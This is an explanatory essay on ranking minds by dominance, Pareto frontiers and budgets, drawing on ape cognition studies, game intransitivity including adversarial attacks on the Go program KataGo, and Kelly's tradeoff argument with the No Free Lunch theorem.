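# Pareto frontiers, resource budgets and dominance orderings of minds

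## Capability profiles, budgets and two ways of ranking minds

A dominance ordering of minds ranks one mind above another only if it does at least as well at every task under consideration and better at one or more. If each of two minds is better at something, the ordering leaves them unranked. A single number, such as an IQ score, instead places every mind above, below or level with every other. The idea comes from economics and engineering, where it is associated with the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and used to compare options on several criteria at once. Applied to people, animals and machines, it bears on whether intelligence is one quantity and on what it can mean to call a machine more intelligent than a human being. Resources matter to both questions because a mind that uses time, energy or computation on one ability usually has less left for the rest.

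### The line and its critics

Much writing about artificial intelligence places all minds on a line. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew one with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the left end and the line continuing far to the right. In a 2015 TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described AI following a similar route from zero to mouse, to chimpanzee, to village idiot, and a few moments later past the physicist Ed Witten. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this assumption the linear model, on which all intelligent beings have at least a rough place on one scale. They point out that talk of exponentially growing intelligence depends on it. A graph of exponential growth needs a quantity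 on its vertical axis, and intelligence cannot be that quantity without a linear ordering.

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, that no such ladder exists and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. Others had already doubted that intelligence is one thing. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who considers "intelligence" only a name for being better at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules. Bostrom's own book, *Superintelligence*, does not consistently treat intelligence as a single dimension either. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, finds three different notions of intelligence in the book: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, a measurable quantity along a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning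 and means-ends reasoning.

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Felten left open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but argued that even if it does, nothing follows about whether one mind can be smarter than another. His example was playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other skills. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and so is clearly the better player even though the skill has many parts. Felten added that people and machines could not be ranked this way, because each was ahead in some aspects of intelligence. Whether minds fall on a single ladder and whether one mind can be better than another are therefore separate questions, and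 distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

### Profiles and task sets

A *capability profile* lists a mind's level of performance for each task or ability considered. The *task set* consists of the tasks on which minds are compared.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a profile of this sort for AI systems in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It has ten entries. Eight are basic faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and attention, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several faculties together. Each entry records the percentage of people the system outperforms in a sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The researchers also describe three hypothetical systems. One has significant weaknesses relative to the sample, one beats the human median on all ten faculties, and one beats the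 best score in the sample on all ten.

A profile can also list abilities on scales that don't depend on other people's scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use 18 scales to rate how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a task demands and how much a language model can supply. In their four-ability example, a system with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) faces a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has enough of the first, third and fourth abilities but only level 2 of the second, where the task needs level 4. The profile can therefore be used both to predict that the system will fail and to explain why.

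The choice of which capabilities to list can change how two systems rank. Burnell and colleagues leave speed of response out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and networks, but they recommend that evaluators measure it as well. Two systems could have identical entries for all ten faculties even though one fixes a programming error in a minute and the other takes six hours. Adding speed to the list would put the faster system ahead.

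### Dominance, and orders with and without gaps

The table below lists three invented minds, their budgets and their scores on three tasks (higher is better). For simplicity, a mind's score on a task equals the number of budget units it allocates to that task.

| Mind | Budget | Arithmetic | Navigation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Birch | 12 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cedar | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

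One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task in the set and better at one or more. In symbols, profile *x* dominates profile *y* when *xᵢ* ≥ *yᵢ* for every task *i* and *xⱼ* > *yⱼ* for at least one task *j*. Cedar dominates Alder because it scores 8 to Alder's 6 at arithmetic and 8 to Alder's 3 at each of the other tasks. Two minds are *incomparable* if each is better than the other at some task. Alder and Birch are incomparable because Alder is better at arithmetic and navigation and Birch is better at translation. Cedar and Birch are also incomparable. Cedar has twice the budget, but Birch has put nearly all of its budget into translation and leads there by 10 to 8.

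Dominance gives a *partial order*, a ranking that has no cycles but may leave some pairs unranked. There are no cycles because if one mind is at least as good as a second at every task, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. (Strictly, dominance orders profiles, so two different minds with the same profile are tied.) A *total order* ranks every pair. If there is only one task, the scores on it give a total order of profiles. With more than one task, some pairs can be unranked, as Alder and Birch are.

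*Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization* (2026) uses the same definition with the signs reversed, for costs that an agent wants to keep low, and applies it to whole trajectories rather than single outcomes. The paper also notes that any finite collection has at least one member that no other member dominates, and the reasoning carries over to minds. A search can start at any mind and keep moving to one that dominates the current mind until there is none. Since dominance never runs in a circle, the search never returns to a mind, so in a finite collection it must stop. Where it stops can depend on where it starts. In the table, a search from Alder ends at Cedar, while a search from Birch ends immediately at Birch.

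If a mind succeeds at a task exactly when each of its abilities meets the demand, as in the four-ability illustration of Zhou and colleagues, then a mind that is at least as able as another on every scale succeeds at every task the other does. Under the same rule, if each mind is ahead on some scale, we can always describe a task that only the first can do and another that only the second can do, by setting each task's demands equal to the ability levels of the mind that should succeed. This rule is a simplification, and Zhou and colleagues recommend predicting success with a trained statistical model rather than by directly comparing ability levels with demands.

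A *scalar measure* is a rule that turns a capability profile into one number. It ranks the pairs that dominance leaves unranked, except for ties, but it requires deciding how much each task counts. The plain sum of scores gives Alder and Birch 12 each and Cedar 24. If arithmetic counts double, Alder leads Birch by 18 to 13, but if translation counts double instead, Birch leads Alder by 22 to 15. Cedar stays ahead of Alder under any positive weights because it scores higher on every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more generally that for any formula that yields a precise level of general intelligence, another formula about as plausible yields a very different result. Their objection applies to the order a formula imposes on pairs like Alder and Birch, but not to the order of pairs like Cedar and Alder.

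Dominance also requires less information than a sum does. It depends only on which mind is better at each task, not on how much better it is or how many points of translation a point of arithmetic is worth. Squaring every arithmetic score leaves the dominance relations unchanged, but it turns the tie between Alder and Birch into a 42 to 12 lead for Alder.

Scalar measures are common in practice. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests AI systems in ten cognitive domains and combines the results into one AGI score, which is 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for its successor GPT-5. The paper calls the profiles behind these scores "jagged" because the systems are strong on tasks that mostly require knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. A reader could not infer that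 pattern from the 57% score alone. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about averages within a single test. The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on the problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but that average gives no informed estimate of whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

### Budgets and the frontier

A *budget* is the resources a mind may use, such as computation, time, memory, energy, data or money. To compare minds fairly, we have to state what each budget includes. Burnell and colleagues favour testing an AI system whole, with its built-in tools. They acknowledge the awkward result that the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. It is reasonable to include the calculator or leave it out, but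 if only one side gets it, the two sides have different budgets.

The *Pareto frontier* for a budget is the set of profiles achievable on that budget that no other such profile dominates. In the example, the frontier for 12 units is every profile whose scores add up to exactly 12. A mind that dominated one of these profiles would score at least as high on every capability and higher on at least one, so its total would exceed the budget. Alder and Birch are both on the frontier. A mind that scored 5, 3 and 3 and left one unit unused would not be, since Alder dominates it. Cedar's profile requires 24 units, so it is not achievable on a budget of 12 but is on the frontier for a budget of 24.

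Minds on the same frontier can divide their budgets very differently. A *specialist* puts its budget into one or a few tasks, as Birch very nearly does, and a *generalist* spreads it over many.

### Two claims that seem to conflict

The tradeoff claim, which is common in engineering, is that nothing can be best at everything on a fixed budget. The dominance claim, which also seems plainly true, is that one mind may be better than another at everything, as the center fielder is better than Felten at every part of the job. Stated loosely, the two claims seem to contradict each other, because it is unclear how a mind can be better at everything if no mind can be best at everything.

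The tradeoff claim and the dominance claim both hold in the table. On Alder's budget of 12 units, the highest possible score at any one task is 12, and a mind that scored 12 at all three would need 36 units, so no mind on that budget is best at everything. The same is true of Cedar's budget of 24 units, on which a specialist could score 24 at any one of arithmetic, navigation or translation, three times Cedar's 8. Cedar therefore faces the same tradeoff as Alder but still dominates it. Both claims can hold because the first is about how a mind compares with every rival the same budget could have produced, while the second is about how it compares with one particular mind, whose budget may be smaller.

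Two different profiles on the same frontier never dominate each other, because the frontier by definition excludes any profile that another achievable one dominates. So if one mind dominates another, either its profile is not achievable on the other's budget, or the dominated mind is off its own frontier and is wasting some of its resources. Both possibilities are consistent with the tradeoff claim. Dominance would contradict that claim only if we also assumed that all minds are on one frontier, with equal budgets and no waste.

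The example assumes a tradeoff, since each unit goes to one task and does nothing for the other two. Real abilities may share resources, as when a good memory helps with both navigation and translation, so getting better at one task need not mean getting worse at another. How strongly tradeoffs limit a particular kind of mind is an empirical question.

Biologists met the same puzzle in animals. An animal that puts more resources into its immune system should have less for growth or reproduction, yet field studies often find no such tradeoff, or find the traits rising together. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* sets out the standard explanation, a model by van Noordwijk and de Jong in which each animal acquires some amount of resources and then divides it among its traits. If three animals each have 10 units and split them 7 and 3, 5 and 5, and 3 and 7 between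 two traits, the animals with more of one trait have less of the other. If three animals instead acquire 4, 10 and 20 units and all split them evenly, they have 2, 5 and 10 units in each trait. The animal with the most resources is then ahead on both traits, although each animal would still have to give up some of one trait to get more of the other. The model predicts a visible tradeoff only when animals vary more in how they allocate resources than in how much they acquire.

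Observed scores are therefore poor evidence about tradeoffs unless we also know the budgets. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* points out that individuals with more resources than others in their population can invest more in both of two competing traits. It concludes that only experiments could reveal such tradeoffs beyond doubt.

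## When one mind dominates another, and how often to expect it

Whether one mind dominates another depends on the task set. On arithmetic and navigation alone, Cedar dominates Birch, because it scores 8 on both and Birch scores 1. If we add translation, where Birch scores 10 and Cedar scores 8, the two minds become incomparable. Adding more tasks can't change that, because Cedar will still be better at arithmetic and Birch at translation.

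### Adding, removing and grouping tasks

If one mind dominates another, adding a task at which the dominated mind does better makes the two incomparable. Major league center fielders dominate Felten at the skills of baseball, but Felten is a computer scientist, and they would presumably stop dominating him if the list included programming. Adding tasks can't reverse a ranking, because the dominating mind keeps its lead wherever it was already ahead. Two minds that are already incomparable stay that way however many tasks are added. If two minds have identical profiles, one new task can put either of them on top.

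This makes dominance claims easy to defeat. For almost any person, we can invent a task at which that person beats everyone else, such as recalling what they ate for breakfast. There is also a theorem that no mind dominates another when the task set includes every computable environment. A dominance claim is informative only if we choose the tasks without regard to which mind we hope will win.

Grouping tasks can also change whether one mind dominates another. If one mind dominates another on a list of tasks, it also dominates on the averages of any groups we sort those tasks into, but the converse is false. Suppose we average arithmetic and translation into one score and leave navigation separate. Cedar's two scores are then 8 and 8, and Birch's are 5.5 and 1, so Cedar dominates Birch on the grouped scores although the two are incomparable on the original three. A system can therefore be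 ahead in every broad category and still be behind on many individual tasks.

### Near-dominance

A single exception breaks dominance, so a weaker relation is useful. One mind *near-dominates* another, with *k* exceptions allowed, if it is at least as good on all but at most *k* tasks and better on at least one. Cedar near-dominates Birch with one exception. People who say one mind is better than another at everything often mean something like this.

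Near-dominance is not a partial order, however, because it can form a cycle. Suppose we allow one exception, and Dogwood scores 3, 2 and 1 on three tasks, Elm scores 2, 1 and 3, and Fir scores 1, 3 and 2. Then Dogwood near-dominates Elm, losing only on the third task; Elm near-dominates Fir, losing only on the second; and Fir near-dominates Dogwood, losing only on the first.

Circles like this become harder to form as the list of tasks gets longer. On any task where the minds in a circle don't all tie, the score must rise at some step around the circle, and each rise is an exception. If there are *d* such tasks and each step allows up to *k* exceptions, the circle must contain at least *d*/*k* minds. That is three minds for three tasks and one exception, as in the example, and 50 for 100 tasks and two exceptions. Exceptions also add up along a chain. If one mind near-dominates a second with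 two exceptions, and the second near-dominates a third with two, then the first is at least as good as the third on all but at most four tasks.

A more serious weakness is that counting exceptions treats all tasks alike. If we split translation into ten tasks, one per language, Birch's one lead over Cedar may become ten. The single exception may also be the task that matters most, as it would be for someone hiring a translator. Dominance avoids both problems because it allows no exceptions.

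### How often chance produces dominance

Suppose we draw two minds at random from the same population and compare them on *d* abilities that vary independently, with no ties. Each mind has an even chance of being ahead on each ability, so the chance that a particular one is ahead on all of them is 1 in 2ᵈ. Either mind could dominate, so the chance that one dominates the other is twice that, or 2¹⁻ᵈ. With two abilities the chance is one half, and with ten it is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%.

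Independence is a strong assumption. People's scores on different mental tests tend to correlate positively, and this makes dominance much more common. Suppose a mind's score on each ability is the sum of a general part, which is the same for all its abilities, and a special part drawn separately for each one. If both parts follow normal distributions with equal variance, any two abilities correlate at 0.5. The first mind dominates the second when its lead in the general part is larger than all of the second mind's leads in the special parts. These *d* + 1 leads are independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the first mind dominates with probability 1/(*d* + 1). The chance that either mind dominates the other is therefore 2/(*d* + 1), or about 18% for ten abilities. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about 46%.

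As abilities are added, dominance becomes rare much faster when the abilities are independent than when they are correlated. With 100 abilities correlated at 0.5, one of two random minds dominates the other about 2% of the time. If the abilities are independent, the chance is less than one in 10²⁹.

So far neither mind has had an advantage. Suppose instead that one comes from a stronger population, so that its expected lead on each ability is twice the standard deviation of the difference between two such minds. It then has a 97.7% chance of being ahead on any one ability. If the ten abilities vary independently around those averages, the probability that it dominates is 0.977 to the tenth power, or about 0.79. With 100 abilities, the same lead gives dominance only 10% of the time. A larger lead can still make dominance likely across that many abilities, since 2.8 standard deviations brings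 the probability back to about 79%.

The table shows how much the chance of one mind dominating another rises when exceptions are allowed. The top two rows count cases where either mind is ahead, while the bottom row counts only those where the stronger mind is ahead.

| Ten abilities | Ahead on all ten | Ahead on nine or more | Ahead on eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no advantage | 0.2% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
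| Correlated at 0.5, no advantage | 18% | 36% | 55% |
| Independent, lead of two standard deviations | 79% | 98% | 99.9% |

The bottom row also applies to measurement error. If one mind is better at all ten tasks, but each true lead is only twice the typical error in measuring it, then about one test in five will show the other mind ahead somewhere, nearly always on just one task. A long list of noisy scores can therefore make a dominated mind look incomparable, so we should check whether an apparent exception is bigger than the noise.

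If abilities are independent, the expected number of minds in a large group that no other member dominates follows from a 1978 result by Bentley and colleagues. With two abilities, if the minds are ranked from best to worst on one, the mind in position *k* is undominated exactly when it is the best of the first *k* at the other, which has probability 1/*k*. The expected number is the sum of these probabilities, so for 1,000 minds it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds, a growth rate that *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018) also uses for independent coordinates.

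Adding abilities raises the number of undominated minds much faster than adding minds does. By the same argument, about 29 minds out of 1,000 are undominated with three independent abilities, 157 with five and 765 with ten. Dominance rules out more than 99% of the group when there are two independent abilities, but less than a quarter when there are ten. Positive correlation between abilities lowers the number of undominated minds. Whether dominance is a useful way to rank real minds depends largely on how strongly their abilities are correlated and how unequal the minds are overall, both of which have to be measured.

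### Children and apes on sixteen tasks

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks concerned the physical world and six the social world. Each participant took every task, in three to five hours of testing spread over several days. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, and its last column names the higher-scoring group where children and chimpanzees differed significantly.

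| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans | Better of children and chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 | |
| Tracking a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 | Children |
| Tracking a reward after a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 | |
| Tracking a reward after it changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 | Chimpanzees |
| Telling which quantity is larger | 71 | 66 | 64 | |
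| Comparing quantities after additions | 64 | 69 | 61 | Chimpanzees |
| Inferring a hidden reward from noise | 85 | 61 | 56 | Children |
| Inferring a hidden reward from shape | 83 | 68 | 64 | Children |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 | Chimpanzees |
| Telling working tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 | Children |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 | Children |
| Understanding hints about a reward's location | 84 | 63 | 65 | Children |
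| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72 | 74 | 73 | |
| Gesturing to suit the other's attention | 59 | 34 | 26 | Children |
| Following another's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 | Children |
| Grasping what someone tried to do | 85 | 59 | 56 | Children |

Children were significantly better at nine tasks and chimpanzees at three, so neither group's average profile dominates the other's. If Herrmann and colleagues had reported only broad averages, the children would have dominated, because both groups scored about 68% on the physical tasks and children led by 74% to 36% on the social ones. Those averages hide the chimpanzees' 51-point lead on the task with the stick.

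Chimpanzees came close to dominating orangutans. They scored higher at 14 of the 16 tasks, four of them by a statistically significant margin, and trailed by two percentage points at the other two. Neither of the orangutans' leads was significant, and measurement error could easily have produced both even if chimpanzees truly dominate orangutans. The orangutans were also younger on average, at 6 years to the chimpanzees' 10, but the chimpanzees' leads in using the stick and in adding quantities remained when Herrmann and colleagues matched the two species for age.

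The study tested whether human beings simply have more general intelligence than other apes. If so, children should have been ahead by about the same amount in both domains, and they weren't. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that human beings evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others. They also allowed that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would explain why children did well on the physical tasks of inferring a reward from noise or shape. On either explanation, one number per species would not predict the results of the separate tasks.

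The table compares group averages, which limits what we can infer about individual minds. Some chimpanzees did better than some children at the tasks children led on average. The children were also toddlers, chosen because schooling had not yet shaped their abilities, so an adult human profile would look very different. Humans designed and ran the tests, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies had found no significant effect of using a human partner instead of an ape, and that the apes were bolder than the children in the test setting.

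The battery has since become a standard for comparing species. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have given all or part of it to ten other primate species and four species of parrot. Lar gibbons, for example, took only six tasks. A species that takes six tasks has fewer chances to show a strength or weakness than one that takes all 16, so it is more likely to be ranked above or below another species. We should therefore compare species only on the tasks they have all taken.

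### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Adult humans outperform chimpanzees at so many things that one clear exception could make the difference between dominance and near-dominance. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) reported one in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. They taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the memory test, five numerals appeared at random positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest time is too brief for the eye to explore the screen.

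The best young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was right about 80% of the time at all three durations. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, and Ayumu significantly outperformed them at 430 and 210 milliseconds. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the human average, so the result left open how chimpanzees in general compare with humans.

The chimpanzees also had much more practice than the students they were compared with. Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student had one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) also found that people could match the chimpanzee after comparable practice. With five numerals, then, the apparent exception to human dominance seems to come from a difference in training.

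With more numerals the answer is less clear. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version of the test online and recorded about 16,500 trials from around 170 players. At five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score. But this version was easier, because the numerals always ran in sequence from 1, so players could work out some of them by elimination. At nine numerals, the best player with much data succeeded in only 18% of 174 trials. Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzees succeeding about 80% of the time with eight. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that Ayumu still appears better than people at the harder versions, but their median player completed only 24 trials, so the practice budgets were again unequal.

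A score on this test reflects both memory and the ability to put numerals in order. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* compared trials in which the numerals disappeared with trials in which they stayed visible. The chimpanzees got worse in both as the number of numerals increased, so part of the difficulty was putting two-digit numerals in order. To include memory in a capability profile, we have to subtract that part first.

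### Winning head to head

Beating another mind in a game or other contest is different from dominating it, because wins can form a cycle, as when rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock.

Cycles can arise without strategy or even a mind. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) describes three double gears, each with a large wheel and a small one at different positions along its shaft. When any two are joined, the large wheel of one meshes with the small wheel of the other, and the gear whose small wheel is engaged turns faster. The wheels are positioned so that gear A turns faster than B, B faster than C, and C faster than A. Dice can form a cycle through chance, as *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) discusses. Suppose one die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, a second 1, 6 and 8, and a third 3, 5 and 7, each number on two faces. The first beats the second, the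 second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. So even on a single task, if performance varies between attempts, "usually scores higher" may fail to rank three minds. Average scores always rank them, though these three dice tie because each averages 5.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that ordinary games can contain very long cycles. The proof treats moves as messages. If each player can send the other *n* bits while both a win and a loss are still possible, then each of 2ⁿ strategies can have its own number. Each player uses the opening moves to announce their strategy's number, decodes the opponent's, and looks up in a fixed table which of the two should win. Both then play to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies.

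In the board game Go, each player can use half of the board to send the other at least 1,000 bits, and either can still win or lose afterwards because resigning is allowed. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even in tic-tac-toe, one can find 47 strategies with any chosen pattern of results among them.

These are strange strategies that often lose on purpose, and people have no reason to play them. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that cycles are common among strategies of middling strength and rare among very strong or very weak ones. With strength as height and the amount of cycling as width, the game looks like a spinning top. They tested this by sampling roughly 1,000 artificial players for most of the games they studied, varying how far ahead the players searched and including some that tried to lose. They put the players an ideal player would mix between in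 the first group, then repeated the procedure on the rest. As predicted, the groups were largest at middling strength, though the Go result comes from a three-by-three board. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform.

If the spinning-top hypothesis is right, results between very strong players should nearly fit a consistent ranking. Rating systems that give each player one number would then lose little information about them. The best-known challenge to this hypothesis comes from Go.

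### A weak player that beats a Go champion's superior

KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. This adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its neural network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. After training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group, a threat that KataGo detects too late. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

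The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. This creates a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues presented this as evidence against the prediction that contests involving very strong players are mostly free of cycles.

The adversary is a counterexample to the simplest version of Czarnecki and colleagues' idea, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Their looser version allows a weak player to beat a strong one in an isolated case, because it only requires a higher group to do at least as well as a lower one when both choose the best mixture of their members. Their experiments were also unlikely to find such a player, because they sampled general-purpose players, while Wang and colleagues trained one to exploit a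 single opponent. A perfect player would have no such weakness, so the result shows that KataGo is further from perfect play than its record against people suggests.

Dominance describes the same facts without a cycle. If we treat beating each opponent as a separate task, the adversary is better at beating KataGo and KataGo is better at beating amateurs, so the two are incomparable. The adversary's wins show that we can't infer "A is the more capable player" from "A beats B", since the wins concern only one entry in each profile.

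KataGo's developer began adding ring-shaped positions to its training in December 2022, and the updated program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this and two other defences had removed the weakness. A newly trained adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 network, which it got to give away two stones disastrously. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched much less.

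In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 positions. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attacks also work on other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, so the cause is probably something they share. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only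 opponents with the same blind spots.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, since new adversaries had to be trained and often won fewer games when KataGo searched more. None of the defences removed the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily learn to defend against the ring attack.

A match in July 2026 shows that this weakness is far from a general lack of strength. 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin started with a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin won the second game by choosing an opening that left less of the board to fight over and then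 protecting the lead. The adversaries of Wang and colleagues and of Tseng and colleagues had no handicap stones.

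## The argument that tradeoffs rule out a mind better at everything

The exceptions to dominance described so far, such as the chimpanzees' skill with a stick and KataGo's blind spot, each concern one pair of minds. Kevin Kelly claimed much more broadly that tradeoffs will keep any machine from being better than people at everything. His essay appeared in *WIRED* as *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) and is also on The Technium.

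### Kelly's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory.
2. Nothing can be optimised on all of them, because a gain on one costs something on another.
3. A general-purpose mind will therefore do each thing less well than a specialist.
4. So no single machine will do everything people do better than they do it.

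Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, noting that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and that a calculator excels at arithmetic. He based his claim that minds face tradeoffs on an engineering maxim, "You cannot optimize every dimension", and on the example of the Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. He thought people exempt minds from this maxim because they mistake their own minds for general-purpose ones.

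Kelly supported the conclusion with a comparison to physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines collectively outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because manufacturers need specialized machines such as cranes and lathes and have had little reason to build one that does everything. Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong and put the chance of a superhuman AI above zero.

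### Hoel's superorganism

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the argument in a July 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective, that contrasts two views of intelligence. The "deistic" view places intelligence on a single scale that runs from rocks to something godlike. In the "evolutionary" view, which Hoel favoured, each intelligence is adapted to a small part of the space of possible problems, much as a species is adapted to its niche.

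Hoel asked readers to imagine a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the fittest organism living there. It would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for its hardiness), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argued that we can define such a creature but could never build one, because a mutation that raises fitness in one environment will often, and perhaps always, lower it in others.

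Hoel drew the same conclusion about minds. He wrote that no single brain or neural network plays perfect Go, instantly finds two matching pixels on a noisy screen, bluffs at poker, factors immense numbers and plans world domination. Even a mind that did fairly well at everything, he argued, would lose to specialists that had given up some abilities to maximise others. He cited work by Julian Togelius, who studies programs that play computer games. No program in that work did well across the whole selection of games, but the programs were simple, so the result doesn't show how a more capable one would do. Hoel also appealed to the No Free Lunch theorem.

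### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered methods of searching for the best of many options. An *objective function* gives each option a value. A search method looks up the value of one option at a time and chooses the next option using only the values it has already seen. The theorem states that any two search methods perform equally well when we average over all possible objective functions, counting each function equally. In symbols, for any methods *a* and *b*, any number of lookups *m* and any sequence *d* of *m* observed values,

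Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where each sum runs over every objective function *f*. Any score that depends only on the observed values must then have the same average for both methods.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box is either empty (0) or holds a coin (1), so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and keeps any coins it finds. Two searchers, Follower and Contrarian, both start with the left box. Follower expects neighbouring boxes to match, so it opens the middle box next if it has found a coin and the right box if it hasn't. Contrarian makes the opposite choice in each case.

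| Left, middle, right | Coins found by Follower | Coins found by Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The searchers tie because, whichever box one opens next, half of the arrangements still possible have a coin in it and half don't. Opening one box cuts the eight possible arrangements to four, and opening a second cuts them to two. Each pair of results, such as a coin followed by an empty box, therefore comes up in exactly two of the eight arrangements, whatever rule the searcher follows. The same counting proves the general theorem, because with *N* options and *K* possible values, every sequence of *m* values comes up for exactly *K*ᴺ⁻ᵐ functions. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of methods that don't, so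 it ties as well.

So no search method dominates another if the task set contains every objective function and both methods get the same number of lookups. A method that did at least as well on every function and better on some would have a higher total, but the theorem implies that the totals are equal.

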